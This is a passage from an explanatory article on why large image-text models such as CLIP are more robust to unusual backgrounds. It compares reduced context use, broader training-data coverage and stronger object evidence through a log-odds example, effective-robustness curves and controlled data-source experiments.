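# Why larger image models cope better with unfamiliar backgrounds: less use of context or broader training data

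## The competing explanations and what each predicts

An image classifier is a program that names the main object in a photograph. Engineers build one by training a neural network on a large collection of photographs with labels or captions, in which certain objects and settings tend to appear together. Polar bears, for example, mostly appear with snow. A network trained on those pictures can use the snow as well as the animal to recognize a polar bear, and it does worse when the bear appears elsewhere. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted wildlife photographs by background and found that one model correctly named 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

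The snow is part of the picture's context, which means everything in an image other than the object to be named, mainly the background but also any accompanying objects. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut or, in much of the technical literature, a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows, which a network may recognize on grassland and miss on a beach. It also describes a toy problem that shows why such cues are hard to spot. A small network learned to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had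 learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape, size and location all predict the label in ordinary test pictures, so only pictures in which they point to different labels can show which of them a network uses.

Models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images lose less accuracy than older models on many tests with unusual settings. Several changes inside a model or its data could produce that improvement, and the test that first revealed it can't distinguish between them.

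"Scale" also needs to be separated into its parts, because laboratories usually increase several things together. These parts include the number of parameters in the backbone (the image-processing network inside a model), the number of training images, and how strictly those images were filtered for quality. Wang and colleagues compared models that differ in only one of these. For example, they compared backbones of different sizes trained on the same two billion images, and models with the same backbone trained on strictly or more loosely filtered data.

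The separation matters because training a larger backbone on the same images does not change which objects appear with which backgrounds. Using ten times as many images from the same source makes every combination ten times as common, so the proportions stay the same. Only a different source or filter changes them. This is one reason Geirhos and colleagues doubted that size alone would help. They wrote that systematic biases survive even in very large and varied collections.

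### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a family of models trained to match web images with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To cover as broad a set of visual concepts as possible, they collected 400 million image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query.

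CLIP has two networks, one for images (the backbone) and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, making each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other 32,767 captions in the batch.

CLIP's training data doesn't mark which pixels belong to the object, so the model learns to encode anything in the image that helps pick the right caption out of the batch. If captions that mention polar bears usually accompany images with snow, it learns to encode snow too. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model with one object cue and one background cue. If the background cue nearly always agrees with the caption and takes up enough of the image, CLIP-style training produces a model that makes large errors on images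 where the background suggests the wrong caption. Their proof covers linear networks and a simplified training objective, so it does not establish how much a real CLIP model relies on backgrounds. It does show that matching images to captions does not by itself protect a model from shortcuts.

CLIP can name objects in images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for every possible answer ("a photo of a polar bear", "a photo of a brown bear"), the text network embeds them all, and the model returns the one most similar to the image. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labeled photographs, the best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labeled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on those images. Any use a zero-shot model makes of context comes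 from its pretraining, the first large-scale stage of training, because there is no later stage.

### Reduced context use, broader coverage and stronger object evidence

Under *reduced context use*, a larger model's answer depends less on the context, whatever the context is. Replacing the snow behind a polar bear with grass, a beach or a car park would hardly change the model's score for "polar bear". The improvement should then carry over to settings that nobody anticipated when collecting the training data.

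The *broader coverage* explanation is that larger models cope better because their training data include more backgrounds. A web collection may include polar bears in zoo enclosures, on summer tundra and in open water, so a polar bear on grass, which an older model got wrong, is no longer unfamiliar. A model could rely on the background as heavily as older models did and still identify the bear, because grass would no longer be strong evidence against a polar bear. This explanation predicts that the model would still fail in settings missing from its training data.

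A more capable model may also do better because it extracts more information from the animal itself, such as the shape of its head or the texture of its fur. This *stronger object evidence* can outweigh a misleading background even if the background influences the model as much as before. It is the least discussed explanation and the easiest to mistake for reduced context use, because both would let the model recognize a polar bear on grass and would also work in settings absent from the training data.

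Coverage describes the training data and context use describes the model, so it is misleading to treat them as rival explanations that we must choose between. Researchers can check coverage by sorting the training images, without running the model. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, propose a quick approximation. They take images that annotators have labeled by factor, such as background or pose, and use a fixed network to compute an average embedding for each factor. Then they assign every image in a candidate training set to the nearest average and count the images assigned to each factor. The counts show roughly which factors vary in the collection, but not which objects appear with the varied backgrounds. Testing context use requires changing the context and checking whether the model's answer changes.

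Both claims can therefore be true of the same model, and the data may be the cause of the lower context use. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on images with a marked background held up well across the models they tested. They suggest that this is because pretraining data contains abundant variation of this kind, which encourages models to "downweight context". This is a conjecture, because they did not measure how much any model used the background. It is also slightly at odds with their finding that, for this factor, the CLIP models followed the same trend as models trained on ImageNet. If varied data lowers context use, the web data did not obviously lower it more than ImageNet did.

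An older experiment gives firmer support for the causal step. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, pasted each one onto a background from a randomly chosen class, and trained a network on the result. When shown backgrounds with no object, this network named the class correctly about 15% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing and 41% to 46% for networks trained on ordinary pictures of the same classes. So training on objects against varied backgrounds can produce a model that hardly uses the background. This training also made the network less accurate on unedited pictures, where the background is a useful clue.

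Xiao and colleagues randomized every background, so even a network that tracked the statistics of its training data scene by scene would have learned to disregard them all. In web data, some scenes occur with many kinds of object, while others occur mostly with one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether variety in some scenes lowers a model's use of all scenes or only of those.

### A worked example in log-odds

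To make the difference exact, suppose a model must choose between two equally common classes, polar bear and brown bear. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of polar bear to the probability of brown bear. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +2.0 means an 88% probability of polar bear, and negative values favor brown bear.

Let the sight of the animal be worth +2.0. The picture shows grass, and in the training data 95 of every 100 bears on grass are brown. The grass is therefore worth ln(95/5) = 2.94 towards brown bear. If the two pieces of evidence add, the total is

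2.0 − 2.94 = −0.94,

and the model answers "brown bear", giving the correct class a probability of only 28%.

The assumption that they add has a precise justification. A theorem in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) covers two cues that are independent of each other once the class is fixed, meaning that among polar bears the look of the animal reveals nothing about the background, and likewise among brown bears. For two classes the best possible prediction then has log-odds of

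(log-odds from the object) + (log-odds from the background) − (log-odds of the class beforehand),

and the last term is zero when the classes are equally common. Real pictures meet the condition only roughly. The rule seems to survive some violation, for in one synthetic dataset that broke the condition a method built on this formula still reached 88.6% accuracy where 90% was attainable, possibly because the violation was slight in the data used for testing.

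A 95:5 split is also a reasonable choice, since Waterbirds, a widely used test of this problem, has the same split. The dataset was made by pasting birds cut from one set of photographs onto landscapes from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test set divides each kind evenly between the two backgrounds.

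Three changes could correct the wrong answer. If broader training data includes enough polar bears on grass to bring the split to 60:40, the grass subtracts only ln(60/40) = 0.41 and the total becomes 2.0 − 0.41 = +1.59. Stronger object evidence leaves the split at 95:5 but raises the value of the animal from 2.0 to 4.0, which gives 4.0 − 2.94 = +1.06. A model that ignores the background keeps the +2.0. All three totals are positive, so the model gets the answer right in each case, and its accuracy on polar bears on grass doesn't show which change was responsible.

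A general form shows where the difficulty lies. Write *s* for the object evidence, *b* for what the background is worth according to the training data, and *w* for the weight the model gives to it, so that the total is

*s* − *w* × *b*.

Stronger object evidence raises *s*, broader coverage lowers *b*, and reduced context use lowers *w*. With *s* at 2.0 and *b* at 2.94, any *w* below about 0.68 gives the right answer. But *w* and *b* affect the answer only through their product, so a model with full weight on a 60:40 background and a model with a weight of 0.14 on a 95:5 background behave identically on grass. Telling them apart requires looking up *b* in the training data or testing on another scene.

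Two more tests are enough to distinguish the repairs. One shows the model grass with no animal in it. The other shows it the polar bear in a setting where the improved training data still has 95 brown bears for every 5 polar bears. For example, the new data might add polar bears on grass but none in forests, where brown bears would still outnumber them 19 to 1. Positive numbers favor polar bear.

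| Change to the model or data | Polar bear on grass | Grass alone | Polar bear in a forest, still 95:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.94 | −2.94 | −0.94 |
| Broader coverage (grass now 60:40) | +1.59 | −0.41 | −0.94 |
| Stronger object evidence (4.0) | +1.06 | −2.94 | +1.06 |
| Reduced context use (*w* = 0) | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |

Shown grass alone, the model with stronger object evidence still answers "brown bear" with 95% probability, as the original did. The model that ignores context can only guess, and the one with broader coverage does little better. The forest picture distinguishes the model with broader coverage, which gets it wrong because it was corrected only for grass. If variety elsewhere in the data had also lowered the general weight *w*, that model would get the forest picture right, so the test bears on the question that Xiao and colleagues' experiment left open.

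The example also shows why the drop in accuracy from a matching to a misleading background is an unreliable measure of how much a model uses context. Suppose snow favors polar bears 95:5, as grass favors brown bears. In the original model, the probability of the right answer falls from 99% on snow to 28% on grass, a gap of 71 percentage points. Raising the object evidence to 4.0 shrinks the gap to 26 points, which looks like a large reduction in the use of context. But the difference in log-odds between snow and grass is 5.89 in both cases, so the model uses context as much as before.

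Ignoring context can also make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, even as it becomes more reliable on odd ones. The original model gave the polar bear on snow +4.94, but a model that ignores the background gives it only +2.0. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* measures the effect of both choices on a synthetic dataset. Its reliable cue was right 75% of the time everywhere, and its unreliable cue was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training sets but only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training produced a model that followed the unreliable cue and scored 9.9% on the test. Avoiding that cue raised the score to about 75%, and using both cues correctly would have allowed 90%. Because context can still be useful, training on a vast and varied collection would not obviously make a model drop it entirely, and any reduction in the weight given to context is more likely partial.

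### What separates the explanations in practice

The values of *s*, *w* and *b* are not known for real models, so researchers study them indirectly, most often by plotting each model's accuracy on an unusual test against its accuracy on a standard one. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line that ordinary models form, which is the accuracy beyond what its standard score predicts. Stronger object evidence should improve both scores and so move a model along the line, while lower context use or broader coverage should move it above the line. More images from the same source should therefore add little effective robustness. Consistent with this, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged on the natural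 shifts it considers.

Background swaps test the mechanism more directly. Xiao and colleagues paste an object onto a background from an image of its own class and then onto one from a random class, and the difference in accuracy is the background gap. Both images are pasted, so the rough edges left by cutting do not count as an effect of the background. Images of the background alone serve as a check. A model that cannot classify them is surely not using the background, but one that can may still disregard it when an object is present, because a large network need not give each kind of evidence a fixed weight. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet models classified more backgrounds correctly and yet had smaller background gaps. This fits stronger object evidence well, but it does not rule out a model that uses the background only when the object evidence is weak.

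The most direct test of coverage is to train a model without the object-background pairings in the test and see whether its advantage disappears. The additive example is again a little too simple, because a large network that saw enough pictures of polar bears on grass could learn that combination as a separate pattern, even if it remained rare compared with brown bears on grass. Coverage could then help both because a pairing appears in training and because it is more common relative to other pairings, and withholding the pairing would remove both effects.

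Attribution methods estimate which parts of an image drove a prediction. They are useful mainly because an error on an unusual background may have another cause. A polar bear photographed on grass may also be farther away or in an unusual pose, and accuracy then falls because *s* is smaller. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) scores CLIP models on both accuracy and reliance on background regions. It attributes the errors under some of its image changes more to general weakness than to misleading backgrounds. It also finds that models trained on curated data rely less on the background, and that larger models are not necessarily more robust. However, the background's share of a prediction can mislead in the same way as an accuracy gap, because it falls when object evidence doubles even if the background's contribution stays the same.

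The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Test | Reduced context use | Broader coverage | Stronger object evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy curves | Models rise above the line on all unusual settings, perhaps with some loss on ordinary images. | Models rise above the line when the data source changes, but not when only the backbone or the number of images grows. | Models move along the line, as accuracy improves on ordinary and unusual images together. |
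| Background swaps | The background gap shrinks for every kind of background, in percentage points and in log-odds. | The gap shrinks for backgrounds that the training data varied and persists for the others. | The gap shrinks in percentage points and stays the same in log-odds. |
| Background-only images | Accuracy falls towards chance. | Accuracy falls for scenes that now occur with many objects and stays high for scenes that still go with one. | Accuracy does not fall, and may rise if the model also reads scenes better. |
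| Withheld pairings | Accuracy on the missing pairings barely drops. | Accuracy drops back towards the level of older models. | Accuracy barely drops, provided the object remains common in other settings. |
| Attribution | The background contributes less to predictions in all settings. | The background's contribution varies by scene, and errors cluster where a scene still points to another class. | The background contributes as much as before, though its share of the total falls. |

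## Accuracy curves and the measure called effective robustness

The first evidence that CLIP copes unusually well with unfamiliar pictures came from plots that compare accuracy on two tests, with one point for each model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on a standard test, usually ImageNet's own. The vertical axis shows accuracy on a shifted test, which uses the same labels but pictures collected differently. Nearly all models are less accurate on the shifted test, so they lie below the diagonal line where the two accuracies are equal.

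Accuracy on a shifted test is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because it rises whenever a model gets better at recognizing objects in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first. The paper therefore defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the shifted test beyond what would be expected from its standard accuracy.

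### Computing effective robustness

The expected accuracy comes from a baseline group of ordinary models. Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained on the usual ImageNet training set, without any technique meant to make them robust. They converted each accuracy *a* into log-odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and fitted a straight line:

log-odds of expected shifted accuracy = *m* × (log-odds of standard accuracy) + *c*.

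The slope *m* and the constant *c* differ from one shifted test to another. Converting the result back into a percentage gives the expected accuracy, and then

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy.

EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), one of the models tested, was trained on 300 million extra images owned by Google and scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The shifted test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. For a model with that ImageNet score, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points, to 79.7%. The model dropped 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. In log-odds, it reached 1.44 where the line predicts 1.37.

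In 2020, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models, many of them designed to be robust, and found that most of the robustness techniques did not help on natural shifts, meaning tests made of unmodified pictures. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and even these were inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images as EfficientNet-L2 was 0.23 points below it. When they trained networks on between one half and one thirty-second of the ImageNet pictures in each class, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the line.

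A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy, so a positive value does not make it useful. Taori and colleagues found an example in networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels. On a test of consistency between neighboring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their shifted accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network trained normally. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

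The log-odds scale matters because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages could not continue indefinitely. Log-odds stretch both ends of the range. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5, and so does going from 90% to 93.1%, so both improvements cover the same distance on the plot. Taori and colleagues chose the scale because it gave the best fit. The line accounts for nearly all of the variation among baseline models on ImageNetV2 (an r² of 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95), a harder test described below.

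### Why the models line up

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested the pattern on more than 3,000 trained models. It held for ImageNet, for satellite images and for estimating the pose of objects in computer-generated pictures. Old methods such as nearest neighbors, which labels a picture by its closest match in the training set, fell on the same lines as deep networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images drawn from one source moved it along the line. The slope is not 1, so the loss in accuracy varies between models.

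Miller and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation for a simplified case. Suppose that two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with *d* dimensions, centered at +*μ* and −*μ* and with spread *σ*. A linear classifier with weights *θ* then has an accuracy that depends only on *θ*·*μ* / (*σ*‖*θ*‖), which is the distance from a cloud's center to the dividing boundary, in units of the spread. The probit, a close relative of the log-odds, converts an accuracy into this distance. Now let the shift multiply the centers by *α* and the spread by *γ*, and move the centers a distance *β* in a random direction *Δ*. The probit of the shifted accuracy becomes

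(*α*/*γ*) × (probit of the standard accuracy) + *β*(*θ*·*Δ*) / (*γσ*‖*θ*‖).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second is the classifier's distance from that line. It is nearly zero when *d* is large, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 97.7% on the standard data would score about 91.9% on the shifted data, and one that scores 84.1% would score about 75.8%.

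In this model, a classifier can leave the line only if its weights are related to the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on data from another source could provide information about that direction. They saw a possible example in wildlife pictures taken by automatic cameras around the world, where the test pictures come from cameras in new places. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained on the wildlife pictures alone. They guessed that this was because ImageNet shows objects from more angles, and they listed background among the other possible causes to investigate. On satellite images, by contrast, ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted test data but left the models on the same line as those trained without it.

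The linear relationship also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumors in tissue samples from some hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from those hospitals, accuracy on samples from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better standard accuracy do worse on the shifted test, and that shortcuts can contribute to this. Researchers therefore need to check for a straight line for each pair of tests and each group of models before computing a distance from it.

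### Zero-shot CLIP far above the line

Radford and colleagues added CLIP to these plots in 2021. For the clearest comparison, they compared their best model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, because the two have the same ImageNet accuracy. The table gives both models' accuracies in percent.

| Test | What the pictures are | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The standard test | 76.2 | 76.2 |
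| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in varied positions and settings | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 2.7 | 77.1 |

On ImageNetV2 the difference is 5.8 points, several times what any model in Taori and colleagues' collection had achieved, and on ObjectNet it is almost 40 points. Radford and colleagues found that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models, and that the best closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. The CLIP models required widely different amounts of computation, but all learned from the same 400 million pairs. Since even the small ones were above the line, backbone size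 cannot be the main reason for CLIP's higher effective robustness.

The 74-point difference in the ImageNet-A row reflects how the pictures were chosen more than the effect of unusual settings. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ImageNet-trained network got wrong, so similar networks score almost nothing on it. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than this network scored close to chance, while for better models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

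ObjectNet is the most relevant of these tests to backgrounds, but it also differs from ImageNet in other ways. Paid volunteers photographed their own belongings with a phone app, varying the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) lists contrast, scale and occlusion (one thing partly hiding another) as further differences. The comparison uses 113 classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share.

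According to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), which reanalyzes the test, ImageNet models lose about 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet partly because they have to classify cluttered scenes instead of single objects. Cropping each image to a box around the object recovers a good deal of that loss. But *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that boxes could improve accuracy by at most about 30 points, which would still leave a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet. The remaining gap has to come from the object itself or the way it was photographed. Cropping also enlarges the object, so removing context would not account for all of the 30 points. CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet could therefore come as easily from recognizing objects in unusual orientations, such as upside-down teapots, as from ignoring the background.

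In a second experiment, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings using the labeled ImageNet pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, with a drop of 3.8 points on ObjectNet. The adapted models' effective robustness was only about as high as that of the best earlier ImageNet models. Because the embeddings were the same before and after, only the way the final step weighed them had changed. Radford and colleagues could not say confidently whether the 9.2-point gain came from exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet.

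In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), versions of CLIP trained further on ImageNet were less robust than the zero-shot versions but kept a significant part of the advantage. CLIP's robustness also depends partly on the wording of the labels. When Radford and colleagues replaced the ImageNet class names with those used by each shifted test, average effective robustness rose by 5 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.3, with the same images and network. Most of the 5-point gain came from a few tests whose classes do not match ImageNet's well.

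### The choice of reference test

All of these plots use ImageNet as the standard test, which matches the training data of only one group of models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of standard test can decide which group looks robust. They trained CLIP models on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, and compared them with ImageNet-trained models on ImageNetV2. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the line for the YFCC models was generally higher. They then made a second standard test from YFCC pictures not used in training, labeling each by looking for class names in its caption. With accuracy on that test on the horizontal axis, the ImageNet models were mostly higher.

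Models tend to score lower on a test that does not resemble their training data. A low score on the standard test lowers the accuracy that the line predicts for the shifted test, so the model can exceed the prediction more easily. Effective robustness can rise because the model does well on the shifted test or because it does badly on the standard one, and readers cannot tell which from a single plot.

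Shi and colleagues' solution was to use both standard tests at once. They replaced the line with a plane:

log-odds of expected shifted accuracy = *m*₁ × (log-odds on the first standard test) + *m*₂ × (log-odds on the second) + *c*.

To fit it, they needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies, so they trained networks on ImageNet, web data and mixtures of both. The effect was largest with LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. The table gives the difference in average effective robustness, in percentage points, by which the LAION-trained CLIP models exceeded the ImageNet-trained models before and after the change.

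| Shifted test | Controlling for ImageNet accuracy only | Controlling for ImageNet and LAION accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 18.9 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 16.3 | −0.4 |
| ObjectNet | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 11.0 | 0.0 |

Adding a second predictor removed almost all of the LAION models' advantage. Their average fell from 5.96 points above expectation to 0.00, and on ObjectNet it fell from 4.24 to 1.77, compared with 1.14 for the ImageNet models. A second predictor always improves a fit somewhat, but here the improvement was very large. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation that the fit explains rose from 22% to 98%.

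The plane also did fairly well with models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. For LAION-trained CLIP models downloaded from the OpenCLIP project, effective robustness on ObjectNet went from 6.94 points to −1.35, and the average over the four tests went from 22.59 to 1.30. The exception was ImageNet-R, where 7.49 of 39.80 points remained. They could not apply the method to OpenAI's original CLIP, because it requires a test set drawn from the training data, which is private. So nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the advantage would remain for the models in Radford and colleagues' plots.

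A web-trained model that scores 40 points higher than a ResNet-101 on ObjectNet does recognize more of the objects, whichever reference test is used. Shi and colleagues' result means only that such a score is about what one should expect of a model that does well on pictures from the web. If the LAION test pictures show objects in many settings, as web pictures often do, a model that handles unusual settings well will also score higher on that test, and controlling for the score will remove the effect of that ability. A reader who wants to know whether CLIP has some special robustness beyond its data should control for both accuracies, but one who wants to know why it copes with unusual settings still has to explain the original gap.

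*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) found that a line fitted to weak models need not extend to strong ones unless the architecture, training objective, data and labeling method stay the same. Experiments that train CLIP from scratch often use only millions of images and produce weak models, so extending their lines to commercial-scale models is a guess. Shi and colleagues also warn that the shifted tests may not be shifted for a model trained on much of the web. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) goes further, suggesting that overlap between training and test data may account for part of CLIP's advantage on natural shifts. Shi and colleagues report that Radford and colleagues considered direct overlap unlikely.

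Newer comparisons favor models trained on images and text together, though they do not settle whether the old line still describes current models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), such models take 14 of the top 15 places for shifted accuracy. The best reaches 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained on a large collection of images without labels or captions. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the difference to more than the amount of data, probably to the language part. But its ranking deliberately does not correct for accuracy on the standard test, so it does not measure effective robustness. The models it compares also learned from different images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports that when models learn from the same images, in this case captioned ImageNet pictures, those trained with captions stay on the ordinary line.

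### What a position above the line can show

With ImageNet as the reference, the curves show that CLIP gains more on the shifted tests than better ImageNet accuracy usually brings. Ordinary models that match it on ImageNet score far lower on those tests, and more training on ImageNet pictures does not close the gap.

These results provide much less evidence about backgrounds. Apart from ImageNet-A, CLIP's largest gains are on artistic renditions, where mainly the style of the picture changes. Web collections contain many drawings and paintings, which may explain the gain. Taori and colleagues raised the same possibility for models trained on other large collections that did well on ImageNet-R. But broader coverage of styles is not evidence about whether the training images include polar bears on grass. ObjectNet is more relevant, but it varies backgrounds together with rotation and viewpoint.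 Wang and colleagues' trend lines for wildlife photographs sorted by background are more relevant still.

Even when a test changes only the background, matching two models on standard accuracy does not rule out stronger object evidence as the reason one does better. In the polar bear example, the original model got +2.0 from the animal and scored +4.94 on snow and −0.94 on grass. Another model that gets +4.0 from the animal and scores the same +4.94 on snow must get only +0.94 from the background, so it would score +3.06 on grass. At equal standard accuracy, more evidence from the object has to go with less from the background, and the model rises above the line because the balance between them has changed.

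The argument fails if the standard score understates how well a model sees objects, and there is good reason to think it does for zero-shot CLIP. A simple classifier on the same embeddings scored 9.2 points higher on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP, so the embeddings contain information that the zero-shot answers did not use. Some of that information may concern the background, but some probably helps to tell similar objects apart. The ResNet-101 that matches CLIP on ImageNet may therefore be a much weaker model, in which case part of CLIP's height above the line would come from stronger evidence about the object.

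Reduced context use and broader coverage are even harder to tell apart. In Miller and colleagues' formula, the term *θ*·*Δ*, the agreement between a model's weights and the direction of the shift, raises the model's accuracy under shift. If the shift makes backgrounds misleading, a model gains as much on a single shifted test by giving less weight to all backgrounds as by giving less weight only to the backgrounds in that test.

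A model can be far above the line even while relying heavily on context. Radford and colleagues warned in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading correlations if its pretraining data and the test share them. If teapots usually appear in kitchens both on the web and in the test photographs, a model that uses the kitchen to recognize the teapot will get the answer right, which will raise its measured effective robustness.

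## Experiments that change the source of the training data

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in five ways. It was trained on far more images, from different sources, with captions instead of class labels. Its training objective was to match images with captions rather than choose among fixed classes, and in zero-shot use its answers depend on how the labels are worded. Accuracy curves for released models are not enough to determine which of these differences put CLIP above the ImageNet line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined all five in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, mostly by training new models that differ in a single respect.

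### ImageNet with its original captions

Fang and colleagues needed one collection with both class labels and natural captions to separate the effect of captions from the effect of images. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release lists the web address of each of its 14,197,122 images. They kept the Flickr addresses for the classes in the standard training set, which left 642,147 images, and retrieved each photograph's title, description and tags. They then removed images outside the standard training set and text containing profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, about a third of the standard training set. The text contains the name of the ImageNet class for 94% of them.

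They trained the same kind of image network on these pictures in two ways, as a CLIP model with the captions and as a classifier with the labels. The classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 31.5% for CLIP. A fair comparison therefore uses classifiers trained on only part of the collection, whose ImageNet accuracy is close to CLIP's. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its last column averages the four shifted tests.

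| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ObjectNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 13.3 |

CLIP falls between the two classifiers on ImageNet and on the average, so captions did not raise it above the classifiers' line. On ObjectNet, CLIP scores about 2 points more than the classifiers' results would suggest. This advantage disappeared when Fang and colleagues replaced the captions with a fixed phrase containing only the class name. The model then scored 50.5% on ImageNet and 13.9% on ObjectNet, compared with 48.7% and 15.8% for the classifier trained on all the images. Natural captions may therefore help slightly on the test with the most varied settings,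 but the effect is tiny compared with the 40-point lead of OpenAI's CLIP on ObjectNet, and it was measured in models that get about nine out of ten ObjectNet pictures wrong.

Fang and colleagues tested whether half a million captions were too few to teach a text network anything useful about robustness. They started from the text network of CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they kept the text network fixed, but effective robustness did not improve.

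To test the effect of the training objective, Fang and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet pictures with methods such as SimCLRv2, which teaches a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one picture. These networks had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations of label wordings on one trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

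For the number of images, they relied on the earlier finding that adding images only moves a model along its line. This rules out dataset size as an explanation only when the added images come from the same source.

### Web photographs in place of ImageNet

Fang and colleagues then switched the training images to YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. CLIP training on this set was already known to produce models above the ImageNet line, and they wanted to know whether training on the photographs without the text would do the same.

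They started with a network pretrained on the YFCC pictures with SimCLR, without any text, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all 14.8 million pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the classifier used no language model and only 11% of the captions. The ImageNet-Captions classifier that scored 33.8% on ImageNet averaged 13.3% on the shifted tests, 5.5 points less than the YFCC classifier.

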